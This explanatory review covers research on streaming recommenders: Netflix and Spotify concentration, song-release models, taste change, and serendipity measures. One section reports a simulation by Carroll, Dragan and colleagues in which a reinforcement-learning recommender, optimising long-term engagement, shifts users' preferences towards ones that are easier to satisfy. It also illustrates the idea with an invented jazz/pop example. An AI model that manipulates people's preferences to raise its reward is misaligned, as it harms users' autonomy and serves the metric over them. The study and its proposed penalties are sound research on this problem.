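| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |
| Titles with a positive rating | +0.57% |

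These changes are small. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration. If that number were 100 for plays under the frozen recommender, it would be 101 under the improving one. For recommendations, it would rise from 100 to 106. But the test covered only two months of work on a system that Netflix had been developing for two decades. An earlier Netflix study estimated that going back to the main algorithm of ten years earlier would cut the number of days on which people watch something by 4%, and the gain in this test was about a twentieth of that.

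People watched more, so the shift did not come from pushing unwanted variety on them. It is less clear whether they liked each title more. The number of titles they finished or watched for at least half an hour rose by 1.3%, but the share of plays that met this standard fell slightly, as did the share that earned a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were of titles people were only mildly interested in, which lowered the average. They tried to correct for this but could not determine whether the titles that replaced superstars were better matches.

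### Why the middle gained

The Netflix researchers explain the result with a model of three titles: a superstar, a middle-tail title and a long-tail title. Each viewer has one favourite, and the recommender tries to identify it. When the evidence is too weak, it falls back on the superstar. If $p$ is the share of viewers who prefer a title and $q$ is the chance that the recommender identifies one of them, the shares of recommendations are

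$$f_M=p_Mq_M,\qquad f_L=p_Lq_L,\qquad f_S=1-f_M-f_L$$

for the middle-tail title, the long-tail title and the superstar. Suppose that out of 100 viewers, 60 prefer the superstar, 30 the middle-tail title and 10 the long-tail one.

| | Middle-tail fans identified | Long-tail fans identified | Superstar recommended to | Middle-tail title to | Long-tail title to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recommender | 50% | 10% | 84 | 15 | 1 |
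| Improved recommender | 60% | 20% | 80 | 18 | 2 |

Accuracy for the long-tail title has doubled, but that adds only one viewer because so few people prefer it. The middle-tail title gains three viewers. Total viewing can also rise, because someone who prefers the middle-tail title may watch nothing when Netflix offers them the superstar.

The model doesn't provide much independent support for the result, because its assumptions include both the fallback on popular titles and the larger gain for the middle tail. The researchers add that the middle tail gains most only at intermediate levels of accuracy, when a recommender already serves fans of the hits well but not yet many other listeners. A new service with little data might not behave this way.

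All six researchers worked at Netflix during the project, and the company benefits from evidence that its recommender spreads attention around. Random assignment protects the comparison from that interest, but the interest could still have affected which tests were published. A more important limit is that both groups had personalised recommendations, so the test doesn't show how concentrated viewing would be without a recommender. If recommenders favour popular titles when they lack evidence, each improvement may only undo some of the concentration that weaker recommenders caused. A lower index also doesn't show that subscribers became less alike, for the reason given in the four-listener example.

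### Would music behave the same way?

Aridor and colleagues expect their model to apply to music if fans of hits already get good recommendations, and if moderately popular songs generate enough data but obscure ones don't. Streaming services probably meet these conditions, but music differs from Netflix in ways that could change the size of the effect.

One difference is the size of the catalogue. The top 5% of 50 million songs is 2.5 million songs, which would include many that few people could name. By Netflix's definition, a shift from a worldwide hit to a little-known band might count as a move from one superstar to another. A useful music study would need to define its groups by number of plays instead.

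Recommendations have less influence over what people hear than over what they watch. They account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix, whereas roughly four in five Deezer subscribers in 2019 chose at least half of their plays themselves. Even at Netflix, concentration fell much less in what people played than in what was recommended. But someone who discovers a song through a recommender may play it a hundred times, so one good recommendation can lead to more plays for a song than for a film.

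Earlier research on iTunes, Apple's download store, does cover music. Schnidman (2026) reports in *Playing to the Algorithm* that Kartik Hosanagar and three colleagues found that personalised recommendations exposed people to a wider range of artists and increased the overlap in what people listened to. Anwar and colleagues report that the recommendations brought together people with similar tastes and people from groups with different tastes. This is a milder version of everyone moving to A and B. But people who buy songs one at a time may respond differently from people who can play anything at no extra cost.

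### National charts grew apart

*Cultural Divergence in popular music* (Bello and Garcia, 2021) compared Spotify's daily top 200 in 39 countries from January 2017 to June 2020 and found that the charts became less alike. This is the opposite of what we would expect if streaming were pushing the whole world towards the same hits. One of the paper's measures divides the number of different songs in the charts by the number of chart positions, which is 7,800 for 39 countries. The result would be about 0.03 (200/7,800) if every country had the same chart, and 1 if no two charts shared a song.

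The measured difference between countries' charts rose from 2017 and levelled off around the end of 2019. Songs that reached the charts in many countries at once became rarer. The number of different artists and record labels also grew, especially near the top of the charts. Countries formed three rough groups, one mostly Western, one of Spain and Latin America, and one of Asian countries and Brazil. Charts became more alike within each group and more different between groups.

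Spotify's recommender may have contributed to the rise. The company made its recommendations more personal in 2019, and Bello and Garcia note that this could have fed people more music from their own country. However, charts from iTunes, a shop where people bought songs, showed a similar rise in a smaller set of countries. Changes at Spotify alone are therefore a less likely cause, although charts on the two services can influence each other. Bello and Garcia think a better explanation is that recording and releasing music became cheaper, which gave people more local songs to choose from. Spotify's audience was also changing, as people who joined later tended to prefer local music. Bello and Garcia tried to limit this problem by leaving out countries where Spotify was still new.

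Charts can't show whether individual listeners became more alike. Suppose one person in France plays song A and another plays B, while one person in Brazil plays C and another plays D. If both French listeners switch to A and both Brazilians to C, the countries have no more in common than before, but listeners within each country now hear the same song. The charts also stop at 200 songs, so they leave out most moderately popular songs and all obscure ones.

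### Which songs get made

Recommenders could also make music more uniform by influencing what record labels release. Schnidman, an economist at Microsoft, built a model of this from 2018 data. In the model, Spotify recommends songs, listeners play or skip them, and labels release a song only if they expect its revenue over three years to exceed its cost. The simulations cover 749 songs that were released in the first nine months of 2018 and reached Spotify's Top 200. The estimated median cost of releasing such a song, which would include marketing, was $1.9 million.

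Schnidman then replaced the personalised recommender with two alternatives. One recommended songs at random, giving each new release a 25% chance. The other recommended songs in proportion to how much people already listened to them.

| | Random recommendations | Popularity-only recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Songs that would not be profitable | 248 of 749 (33%) | 452 of 749 (60%) |
| Benefit to listeners, compared with personalised recommendations | −1.9% | −5.3% |
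| Average length of profitable and unprofitable songs | 210 and 202 seconds | 209 and 206 seconds |
| Average tempo of profitable and unprofitable songs, in beats per minute | 140 and 94 | 153 and 107 |

Recommending by popularity made some songs far more profitable and most songs unprofitable, a superstar effect like the one at Music Lab. Personalised recommendations supported more songs than either alternative. Schnidman still concludes that recommenders have reduced the overall variety of music, but the tempo results suggest the opposite. Without personalisation, the songs that drop out are mostly slow, which would narrow the range of tempos.

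The paper's summary gives 8 seconds as the effect of random recommendations on song length, but this is the difference in average length between songs that stay profitable and songs that don't. The 749 songs averaged about 207 seconds, and the 501 that stayed profitable averaged only about 3 seconds more. The spread of lengths did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Schnidman also found that songs on Billboard's Hot 100, the main American singles chart, were about 12 seconds shorter after streaming arrived in the United States in 2011 and a further 24 seconds shorter after Spotify introduced its recommender in 2015. That comparison can't separate the effect of recommenders from the effects of other changes in those years. Spotify pays for each play that passes 30 seconds, and listeners can fit more short songs into an hour, so labels would have had a reason to shorten songs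 even without a recommender.

The estimate that Spotify's recommender favours short songs is also weaker than it looks. Schnidman could not observe how Spotify scored songs, and so assumed that the recommender promotes songs people tend to play to the end. This assumption gives shorter songs an advantage in the model, because a two-minute song is easier to finish than a five-minute one. The audio features and listener details used to predict whether people finish a song explain less than 1% of the variation.

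The simulations include only songs that had already reached the Top 200, so they can't show what happens to musicians in the middle or the long tail, whose songs cost far less to make. They also hold listeners' preferences fixed, but a recommender could change demand as well as supply if hearing more of one kind of music makes people like it more.

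## Can recommendations change what a person likes?

Whether someone plays a song is a poor measure of whether they like it. They may let a recommended song run because their phone is in the next room, and they might love another song that no recommender has offered them. A service controls what it offers and strongly affects what people play, so researchers can learn little about what people like from a change in either.

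A difference that lasts after the recommendations stop would be better evidence. Suppose a service adds jazz to some subscribers' personal mixes for three months. The table gives invented figures for jazz's share of everything they play.

| | Before | While the mix has extra jazz | Two months after it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got no extra jazz | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Extra jazz, no lasting effect | 5% | 25% | 7% |
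| Extra jazz, lasting effect | 5% | 25% | 12% |

The bottom two rows differ only after the extra jazz stops. Without the top row, a researcher might mistake the rise from 5% to 7% for a lasting effect. Listening drifts even without an experiment. *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* reports that people explore new music in bursts and that their exploration varies with the seasons.

Even a lasting rise could mean that a person has discovered music that already suited them. Asking people to rate unfamiliar jazz recordings before and after the trial would help to show whether their taste has changed. If the ratings rise, it probably has. If the ratings stay the same but people search for jazz more often, they have probably just learned where to find music they would always have liked.

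### Hearing the same song again

A recommender could change what people like simply by repeating songs. People come to like something more because they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Experiments have found this effect with images, words, simple sounds and music. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne explained the effect by proposing that as people get used to something, they notice more in it and enjoy it more, but they also get bored. If the boredom builds up more slowly than the enjoyment, liking rises at first and later falls, in an upside-down U curve.

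The laboratory evidence for that curve is weaker for music than for other things. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) describes a review by Montoya and colleagues of 268 curves from 81 articles. Overall, liking rose and then fell, but for sounds it fell and then rose. Another review, by Chmiel and Schubert, found that 50 of 57 studies of musical preference fitted the upside-down U or a part of it. That is a lenient test, since a study in which liking only rose or only fell would pass.

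Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin work at Deezer, where they looked for the same curve in listening records. They took seven albums released on 19 November 2021 and followed 125,000 people who each encountered at least one of the 124 tracks 40 times within two months. Having no direct measure of liking, they recorded whether a person kept the song playing for at least 30 seconds. They fitted this formula, in which $x$ is the number of encounters and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the sum into a probability:

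$$P(\text{keeps listening})=\Phi(0.7952+0.0048x-0.0002x^2)$$

The probability that people keep listening peaks at 0.0048 / (2 × 0.0002) = 12 encounters. By this formula, it rises only slightly, from 78.9% at the second encounter to 79.5% at the twelfth, then falls to 74.8% at the fortieth. The formula doesn't fit the data exactly, so the true rise may be somewhat larger. The people in the sample were also mostly fans, so their interest had little room to grow. For 30 classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, interest only fell.

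In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) then followed a wider sample of 52,000 people who played tracks released in August 2022. They counted a track as heard through if the person played more than 80% of it, and grouped each person-track pair by how often the person eventually played the track. In every group, people heard about 62% of tracks through on the first encounter. After that, interest rose and then fell for tracks that people encountered 17 to 50 times, but only fell for those they encountered 5 to 16 times.

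This pattern doesn't show that repetition caused the liking. Two friends might each play a new song five times. One grows to like it, perhaps because it was playing at a good party, and plays it 35 more times, while the other stops. The first friend is in the group with many plays because they grew to like the song, so that group would show a rise in liking even if repetition had no effect. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how often each person hears the music.

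The 2023 study also turned the idea into a model that a recommender could use. Like the embeddings described earlier, it places people and songs in a space. Each play brings a song closer to the listener, and the effect of each play fades with time:

$$d_{\text{now}}=\max\Big(d_0-\lambda\sum_j (t-t_j+c)^{-\delta},\;0\Big)$$

Here $d_0$ is the starting distance, $t-t_j$ is the time since play $j$, $\lambda$ sets how much a play matters, $\delta$ sets how fast its effect fades, and $c$ stops a very recent play from counting too much. With a starting distance of 1, $\lambda$ = 0.3, $\delta$ = 0.5 and $c$ = 1 day, a song the person played three and eight days ago is at a distance of 1 − 0.3 × (0.50 + 0.33) = 0.75. If they don't play it for another 30 days, the distance rises to 0.90. In this model, interest is highest at an intermediate distance, where the song is neither too unfamiliar nor too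 familiar.

The model moves one song closer to the listener and doesn't change their other tastes. Some earlier models moved the listener towards every song they played, which implies that a new taste pushes out an old one. Sguerra and colleagues object that a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. The model can't show whether growing fond of one techno track makes a person like techno, because it moves only that track, and the effect would have to spread to songs they haven't heard.

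### Getting to know a new genre

Deezer's records suggest that people moving into a genre that is new to them tend to start with popular, less typical tracks. For *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati and three colleagues studied 4,070 people's listening in 2022. They divided the music into 128 clusters of songs that often appear in the same playlists, treated six months of listening as each person's established taste, and then tracked the first ten songs each person played from any new cluster.

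The first song's popularity score was about 26% above the cluster's average. The researchers used a logarithmic scale, so if a typical song in the cluster had 1,000 plays, the first song would have about 6,000. In their fitted trend, the first song was also about 9% further than average from the centre of the cluster, where the most typical songs are, while the tenth was about 23% closer than average.

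People who said they were curious about unfamiliar styles explored only slightly more than others. Those who agreed that they were curious explored about 8.5 clusters in a week, compared with 7 for those who fully disagreed. Across everyone, the correlation between stated curiosity and exploration was 0.06.

None of this shows that exploring changed anyone's taste. The study left out any song that a person played only once in the year, so it missed songs that people tried and dropped. The people who reached a tenth song had also liked the cluster enough to carry on.

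Experiments can test whether a recommender gets people to explore and whether their listening changes afterwards. In a single-session experiment in 2021, Liang and Willemsen gave people a tool for exploring genres. People chose genres further from their usual taste when the tool listed those genres first, though this effect was weaker for people who were more engaged with music.

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, ran a longer version with four sessions over six weeks. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four. Each person picked one of 13 genres and received a playlist from it. The tool scored songs with a weight $w$, which sets how far the playlist follows the person's own taste:

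$$\text{score}=w\times\text{fit to the person}+(1-w)\times\text{fit to the genre}$$

Suppose one classical piece has a fit of 0.9 to the person and 0.3 to the genre, while another has a fit of 0.4 to the person and 0.9 to the genre. If $w$, the weight on personal fit, is 0.8, the pieces score 0.78 and 0.50, so the first ranks higher. If $w$ is 0.2, they score 0.42 and 0.80, so the second ranks higher. Liang and Willemsen randomly set $w$ to 0.8 or 0.2 for each person's first playlist. From the second session, people could set $w$ themselves with a slider.

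After a week, people who had started with the genre-typical playlist set the slider 0.08 lower than the others did. That difference faded in later sessions, and the average setting settled at around 0.6 whichever playlist people had started with. Interest in the playlists also fell. After the first session, 86% of people said they had listened to their playlist more than once, but after the third only 55% said so.

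Liang and Willemsen also compared each person's most-played Spotify tracks at the start and after six weeks. On average, the tracks moved closer to the chosen genre by 0.034, on a scale of about 0 to 1. The shift was larger for people who had started with the genre-typical playlist. Because the first playlist was assigned at random, this is some evidence that it affected what people played.

These results are weak evidence that people's tastes changed. Participants had agreed to listen to the playlists, and those plays could have put the songs among their most-played tracks. A genre-typical playlist would then move the measure further simply because its songs are more typical. The study also had no comparison group without the tool, and nobody checked what people played after they stopped using it.

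The experiment suggests that no single way of introducing people to a genre suits everyone. When the chosen genre was far from their usual listening, people were more satisfied with the genre-typical playlist than with the personalised one. This seems to conflict with the Deezer finding that people start with less typical songs, but Liang and Willemsen's participants had deliberately picked a genre to explore, whereas many Deezer users may just have come across a popular song.

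### A month of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, checked what happened after the recommendations stopped. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 from Italy, Spain and Portugal who were not keen listeners of electronic music. Each person went four weeks without recommendations, then heard a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks, then went another four weeks without recommendations.

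The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups, using a method that kept the groups similar. One group heard a different electronic genre each day, 20 in all, while the other heard only trance. After each mix, people rated it and could open a playlist of the full tracks. The analysis covers the 94 people who took part regularly.

The researchers measured openness by asking whether people would be willing to hear an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. Each yes added a point, for a score from 0 to 5. They also used a timed sorting test to measure whether people associated electronic genres with pleasant or unpleasant words, and a questionnaire about stereotypes.

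| | Varied genres | Trance only |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened the playlist, median per session | 15 | 9 |
| Playlist views, median per session | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Total of like ratings, median per session | 9 | 13 |
| Open to an hour a week or more, before | 73% | 76% |
| Open to an hour a week or more, a month after the mixes ended | 86% | 82% |

The varied mixes made people more curious, though people seemed to like them slightly less. Some people opened the playlists for mixes they had disliked. Recommenders that learn from ratings or skips may therefore miss a person's interest in music they did not enjoy at first.

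The results for lasting attitudes are much weaker. Across both groups, openness rose after the four weeks of mixes (p = 0.05). A month later, the difference from the start was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). That doesn't prove the effect faded, because both differences were small and the median score was 4 out of 5 throughout. The sorting test showed only a slight shift towards neutral.

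Porcaro and colleagues found no clear difference in openness between the two groups at the end. The estimated gap was 0.09 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Openness rose slightly overall, but both groups received recommendations, so the rise might have come from taking part in a paid study and answering the same questions six times. Their description of long-term impacts on attitudes goes further than these results support.

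The clearest lasting difference was in what people believed about electronic music. Before the mixes, 79% of the varied group disagreed that it mostly has acoustic instruments. Afterwards only about half did, and this was still true a month later. The trance group hardly changed. The statement was one of 16 stereotypes in the questionnaire, so the change could be due to chance, but it fits what the varied group heard, which included electroacoustic music. People can learn that a genre is broader than they thought without liking it more.

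The experiment was also a weak test of what a streaming service might do, because twenty mixes of three minutes add up to only one hour of music. By the 2019 Deezer figures given earlier, a subscriber who relied on algorithms and played an average number of songs would hear about 200 hours of algorithmic recommendations a year.

The other experiments were short too. Liang and Willemsen's lasted six weeks. The podcast trial lasted two weeks, and Holtz and colleagues found that its effects faded quickly once it ended. These trials provide little evidence that a few weeks of recommendations change taste, but they don't test the effects of years of recommendations.

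### Recommended songs that people later choose

Longer-term listening data can show whether people return to recommended songs on their own. *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* followed 2,701 people for about two years after they joined Deezer in September 2017. Shakespeare and Roth count a song as adopted if a listener first heard it through a recommendation and later played it on their own initiative.

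The researchers gave less credit to songs that the service had recommended many times before the person chose them, since the person may have come across those songs elsewhere. A song recommended $r$ times before the person chose it counts as $1/\sqrt{r}$. If a listener hears ten new songs on Flow and later looks up two of them after one hearing and one after four, the adoption score is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.25, although the listener adopted 30% of the songs.

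| Type of listener | Share of people | Adoption score, algorithmic songs | Adoption score, editorial songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very organic | 66% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Organic | 16% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Organic and editorial | 10% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Algorithmic | 8% | 0.09 | 0.14 |

People who relied most on algorithms adopted the smallest share of the songs recommended to them. Shakespeare and Roth suggest that these listeners use recommendations passively, much like a radio. But they hear so many recommended songs that even a small share can be a large number. For example, someone who hears 2,000 and adopts 9% gains 180 songs, while someone who hears 40 and adopts 25% gains 10. After the same discount, songs adopted from algorithms made up about 8% of the songs that the algorithmic listeners chose for themselves, compared with about 1% for the very organic listeners.

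Recommendations affect what people later choose, at least for some songs, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they change people's taste. A recommender tries to find songs that suit the taste a person already has, and those are the songs people are most likely to adopt. Some adopted songs may also be favourites that the person knew before joining Deezer.

### Could a recommender gain by changing its listeners?

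Any change in taste discussed so far would be a side effect of recommendation. There is also a worry that a system trained to maximise listening over a long period would do better by changing what people like.

Suppose a service recommends ten songs a month to a jazz fan. In this example, jazz fans' tastes are hard to predict, so the listener plays only six of ten jazz songs. Pop fans are easier to predict and play eight of ten pop songs. If the service recommended ten pop songs, the jazz fan would play only four in the first month, but suppose that month turned them into a pop fan.

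| Songs played in total | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service keeps recommending jazz | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| The service switches to pop | 4 | 12 | 92 |

A system recommends jazz if it maximises this month's plays, but pop if it maximises the year's plays. Recommending pop shifts the listener's taste towards it, even if nobody at the company intends this. The play records then make the recommendations look successful, because the listener does play more of what the service recommends. With their original taste, though, they would have played only 48 of the year's 120 pop songs.

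The switch doesn't have to work every time. Suppose the service tries pop for a month and goes back to jazz if the listener's taste hasn't changed. If the chance of a change is $p$, the expected total for the year is

$$4+11\,[8p+6(1-p)]=70+22p$$

This is more than the 72 plays from jazz whenever $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. A small chance of changing someone's taste can be enough, because a failed attempt loses only two plays.

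Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this idea in a simulation. They represented each person's preferences as a direction on a circle and made choices more predictable for some preferences than for others. Simulated people moved towards preferences that they expected the recommendations to satisfy better. The researchers then trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole simulation. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

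Both recommenders shifted people's preferences, but the long-term one shifted them much more and gathered them in one region of the circle. The next table scores the content people chose by the preferences they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The last column is for a long-term recommender that was also trained to score well on the second and third measures.

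| Preferences used for scoring | Short-term | Long-term | Long-term with the added rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest when judged by people's current preferences, but its content had no value when judged by their original ones. Adding the other two rewards largely prevented this, though it reduced engagement by about 30%. But people's tastes also change for good reasons, and Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that tries to keep them fixed. Whether a particular change wrongs the listener is a question about autonomy, and measuring the size of the change can't answer it.

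Carroll and colleagues found this in a simulation designed so that the recommender would benefit from changing people's preferences. They acknowledge that real preferences are more complex, and wrote in 2022 that the extent of such manipulation in practice had yet to be measured. Such manipulation could happen in music only if some tastes were more profitable to serve than others, recommendations could shift people towards them, and the company trained its system on results that arrive months later.

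The short trials offer only limited reassurance about the second condition. They suggest that people may return to their old habits when recommendations stop, but in the jazz example the pop recommendations never stop. The service would still benefit from a change that lasted only as long as the recommendations. A service could test for such a change by randomly assigning new subscribers to short-term or long-term recommenders for several years, then asking both groups to rate the same unfamiliar songs.

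## Can a recommender produce serendipity?

Even if a recommender doesn't change what someone likes, it could lead them to music they would never have looked for. Serendipity is an encounter with something unexpected that the listener comes to value. The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word in 1754, after a tale about three princes who kept discovering things they weren't looking for. According to *What Is Serendipity?* (Binst, Michiels and Smets, 2025), research on recommenders usually requires a serendipitous item to be relevant, new to the person and unexpected. In music, relevant roughly means that the person likes it.

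A song can be new to someone without being unexpected. Zhang, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2011), in *Auralist*, give the example of recommending John Lennon to a Beatles fan. The table lists other songs the same fan might hear.

| Song | Liked | New to the fan | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourite Beatles song | Yes | No | No |
| An unheard John Lennon song | Yes | Yes | No |
| An unheard techno track | No | Yes | Yes |
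| An unheard Brazilian song from 1968 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the Brazilian song is serendipitous. Diversity describes a set of songs, and a playlist that covers five genres the fan already plays is diverse but contains no surprises. Randomness describes how someone picked the songs. A song drawn at random from the whole catalogue would almost always be new and unexpected, but the fan would seldom like it. If they would like one song in 200, a random playlist of 20 would have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one they liked.

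*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that some researchers call an item serendipitous only if the person was unaware of it, while others only require it to differ from the person's current preferences. When measuring serendipity, researchers often score relevance by how close an item is to a person's past choices, and unexpectedness by how far it is from them. If a song's relevance is 0.8 on such a scale, its unexpectedness is 0.2. The two scores add up to 1 for every song, so their sum can't identify the serendipitous ones.

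### Scoring a list of songs

One way round this is to define the unexpected as whatever a very simple recommender would not have suggested. A common formula of this kind builds on Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010), in *Beyond Accuracy*:

$$\text{serendipity}=\frac{|(R\setminus B)\cap U|}{|R|}$$

Here $R$ is the recommended list, $B$ is an obvious baseline list, such as the most popular songs, and $U$ is the set of songs the person finds useful. The score is the share of recommended songs that the person finds useful and that are not in the baseline. Suppose a service recommends ten songs to the Beatles fan, and the baseline is the 100 most-played songs of 1960s rock.

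| Songs recommended | In the baseline? | Liked | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hits by the Beatles and the Rolling Stones | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Two little-known Beatles album tracks | No | 2 | 2 |
| One Brazilian song from 1968 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Three techno tracks | No | 0 | 0 |

The score is 3/10, or 0.3. But a Beatles fan probably knows the two album tracks and would not be surprised to hear them. The formula counts them because it doesn't account for what the person knows or expects. The score also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were the songs Beatles fans play most, it might include the album tracks, and the same ten songs would score 0.1. The formula can also undercount, because a worldwide hit may surprise someone who has never heard its genre. And it records only whether the person likes a song at the time, so it misses songs they come to like later.

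Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, compared four elaborate formulas for measuring serendipity with people's own ratings of products on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, and films on the website MovieLens. The best formula had a correlation of only 0.05 with the shopping ratings and 0.06 with the film ratings.

One formula for serendipity gave relevance a weight of 70% and unexpectedness 30%. An item that fits someone perfectly but doesn't surprise them at all would score 0.7, while one that fits half as well but is a complete surprise would score 0.65. As might be expected, the formula's correlation with people's ratings was below 0.01. But a formula that gives zero to any item lacking either quality reached only about 0.04, so the weights are not the only problem.

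Kang and colleagues also asked language models to predict the ratings from the last ten items each person had bought, clicked on or rated. Without any examples, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.11 with the actual ratings. The best set-up reached 0.215, which explains less than 5% of the variation in ratings. Newer models may do better, but ten recent items contain little information about what a person expects.

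### What listeners call a lucky find

Binst and colleagues interviewed 17 people in Belgium about discoveries they had made through recommenders, including Spotify's. One listener enjoyed hearing songs on Discover Weekly that he already knew but had not played in years. Another found a Belarusian new wave band through Spotify's song radio, explored the genre with friends, and now goes to a festival in The Hague with them every year. A strict three-part definition of serendipity could exclude both cases, because the songs were not new to the first man and the band fitted a taste the second already had.

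Binst and colleagues therefore propose a broader definition, in which the person was not looking for the item and the encounter feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. "Fortuitous" covers items that are unexpected or hard to find alone, or that reveal an interest the person was unaware of. "Refreshing" covers a return to old favourites as well as new things. The definition rests on interviews with only 17 people, ten of them in their twenties. It is also based on discoveries that people remembered, so it can't show how often recommenders produce them. Many interviewees struggled to recall any recommendation that had improved their lives.

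Earlier studies may also have measured novelty instead of serendipity. Binst and Smets (2026) report in *The Serendiptionnaire* that researchers often use the ResQue questionnaire, which has no question about serendipity and uses questions about novelty instead. A service that played unfamiliar but dull songs could score well on it. Binst and Smets wrote a replacement and revised it over 27 interviews until people understood each question as intended.

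### Trading accuracy for surprise

Auralist is an early music recommender designed to surprise people. Zhang and colleagues built it using 2008 listening data from 360,000 users of Last.fm, a website that logs what people play. Its basic version recommends artists whose fans resemble the fans of artists the person already plays. The full version blends that ranking with a small preference for artists who attract many kinds of listeners and a larger one for artists at the edge of the person's usual music.

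To find the edge, Auralist takes the artists in the person's history who resemble the candidate and calculates what share of the pairs among them also resemble each other. Suppose a candidate resembles four artists, which make six pairs. If all four are similar folk singers, all six pairs match and the score is 1. If two are folk singers and two are jazz musicians, two pairs match and the score is 0.33. Auralist ranks candidates with low scores first, so it places an artist who links folk and jazz above another folk singer.

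The full version did very badly on a standard accuracy test. The researchers hid some of the artists each person had played and checked how many appeared in the top 20 recommendations. The basic version found about 16% of them and the full version less than 1%. But this test counts a good artist the person has never heard as a mistake, so Zhang and colleagues also asked 21 people, aged 18 to 27, to compare the two versions. Each person named six artists they liked, got two unlabelled lists of 20 recommended artists, and listened to short samples of those they didn't know.

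| Average per person | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, from 1 to 5 | 2.08 | 2.96 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 3.82 |
| Artists they liked and already knew | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Artists they liked and didn't already know | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Artists they liked, didn't already know and found surprising | 1.8 | 4.1 |

People enjoyed the full version's list a little less on average but found twice as many new artists they liked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the full version was more satisfying overall, but this is less certain. Twelve people preferred it, seven preferred the basic version and two were neutral. If the 19 people with a preference had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about 36% of the time. The comments suggest that people wanted different things. Several were glad to hear about new bands, while one found the full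 version's list "way too jazzy".

*How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger survey, of people who used the shopping platform Taobao. Hong Kong Baptist University, which ran the project, says more than 3,000 people took part. Chen and colleagues fitted a path model, which estimates how strongly each answer predicts the others, and concluded that serendipity makes people more satisfied. But the same people rated both serendipity and satisfaction in one survey, so someone in a good mood might have given high marks to each. Randomly assigning people to different recommenders would give stronger evidence. People probably also differ in how much they welcome surprise. Kang and colleagues' language models predicted ratings better when they had additional information, such as a person's curiosity.

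How a service presents a song may also matter. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) reports a study of introductions to songs outside people's usual taste. People were most likely to become interested when the introduction absorbed them in a story. Learning about the artist or the music's social background had a weaker effect but was easier to achieve. So a recommender might pick the right song and still fail to produce serendipity, because the listener has no reason to give it a chance.

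### New meaning for familiar songs

Shuffle can surprise people without adding any new music. In *Abdicating choice*, Leong, Vetere and Howard (2008) studied people who let an iPod pick songs at random. Choosing can be unpleasant when someone has a large library and no strong preference. The researchers observed that leaving the choice to chance relieved this and sometimes improved listening. They also argue that randomness "defamiliarises" music, so a familiar song can seem strange or fresh when it comes up in an unusual place.

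Leong and colleagues continued this work in *Experiencing coincidence during digital music listening* (2012), which examines the coincidences people report. Suppose someone is packing to leave a flat, and shuffle plays the song they had on repeat the week they moved in. The player has no information about the move, so the listener makes the connection. Rung-Huei Liang's *Designing for Unexpected Encounters with Digital Products* similarly describes serendipity as a process in which people make meaning out of unexpected things.

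The formula for scoring lists would miss such a moment, because the song is surprising only in that place and at that time. But we can't tell from accounts of coincidences how common they are, because shuffle also produces many sequences that mean nothing to the listener, and people have little reason to remember those.

### Language models that look for surprises

Shopping apps have run the largest tests of language models designed to produce serendipity. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system on Taobao's homepage. One language model summarises a shopper's history as a short profile. Another uses the profile to write the title of a product that might surprise and please the shopper, and the app searches for matching items. To train the second model, Xi and colleagues had larger language models score its suggestions for serendipity, and people decided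 the close cases.

In a two-week test against Taobao's previous system, the share of displayed items that counted as serendipitous rose from 18% to 24%, and purchases of such items rose by 28%. Total purchases fell by 0.7%. Xi and colleagues also compared shoppers who had the whole approach with a small group who had no serendipity features for four months. Total purchases were 1% higher with the features, and 3% more people scrolled past 200 items.

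These results depend on a loose definition of serendipity. In the live tests, an item counted as serendipitous if its category, brand or seller had not appeared in the person's recommendations on the last ten days they visited. A second brand of running shoe would therefore count for a shopper who had been shown only one. Scrolling further may mean that people are enjoying themselves or haven't found what they want. The tests are good evidence that a service can show people less familiar things without losing sales, but not that people felt lucky to find them.

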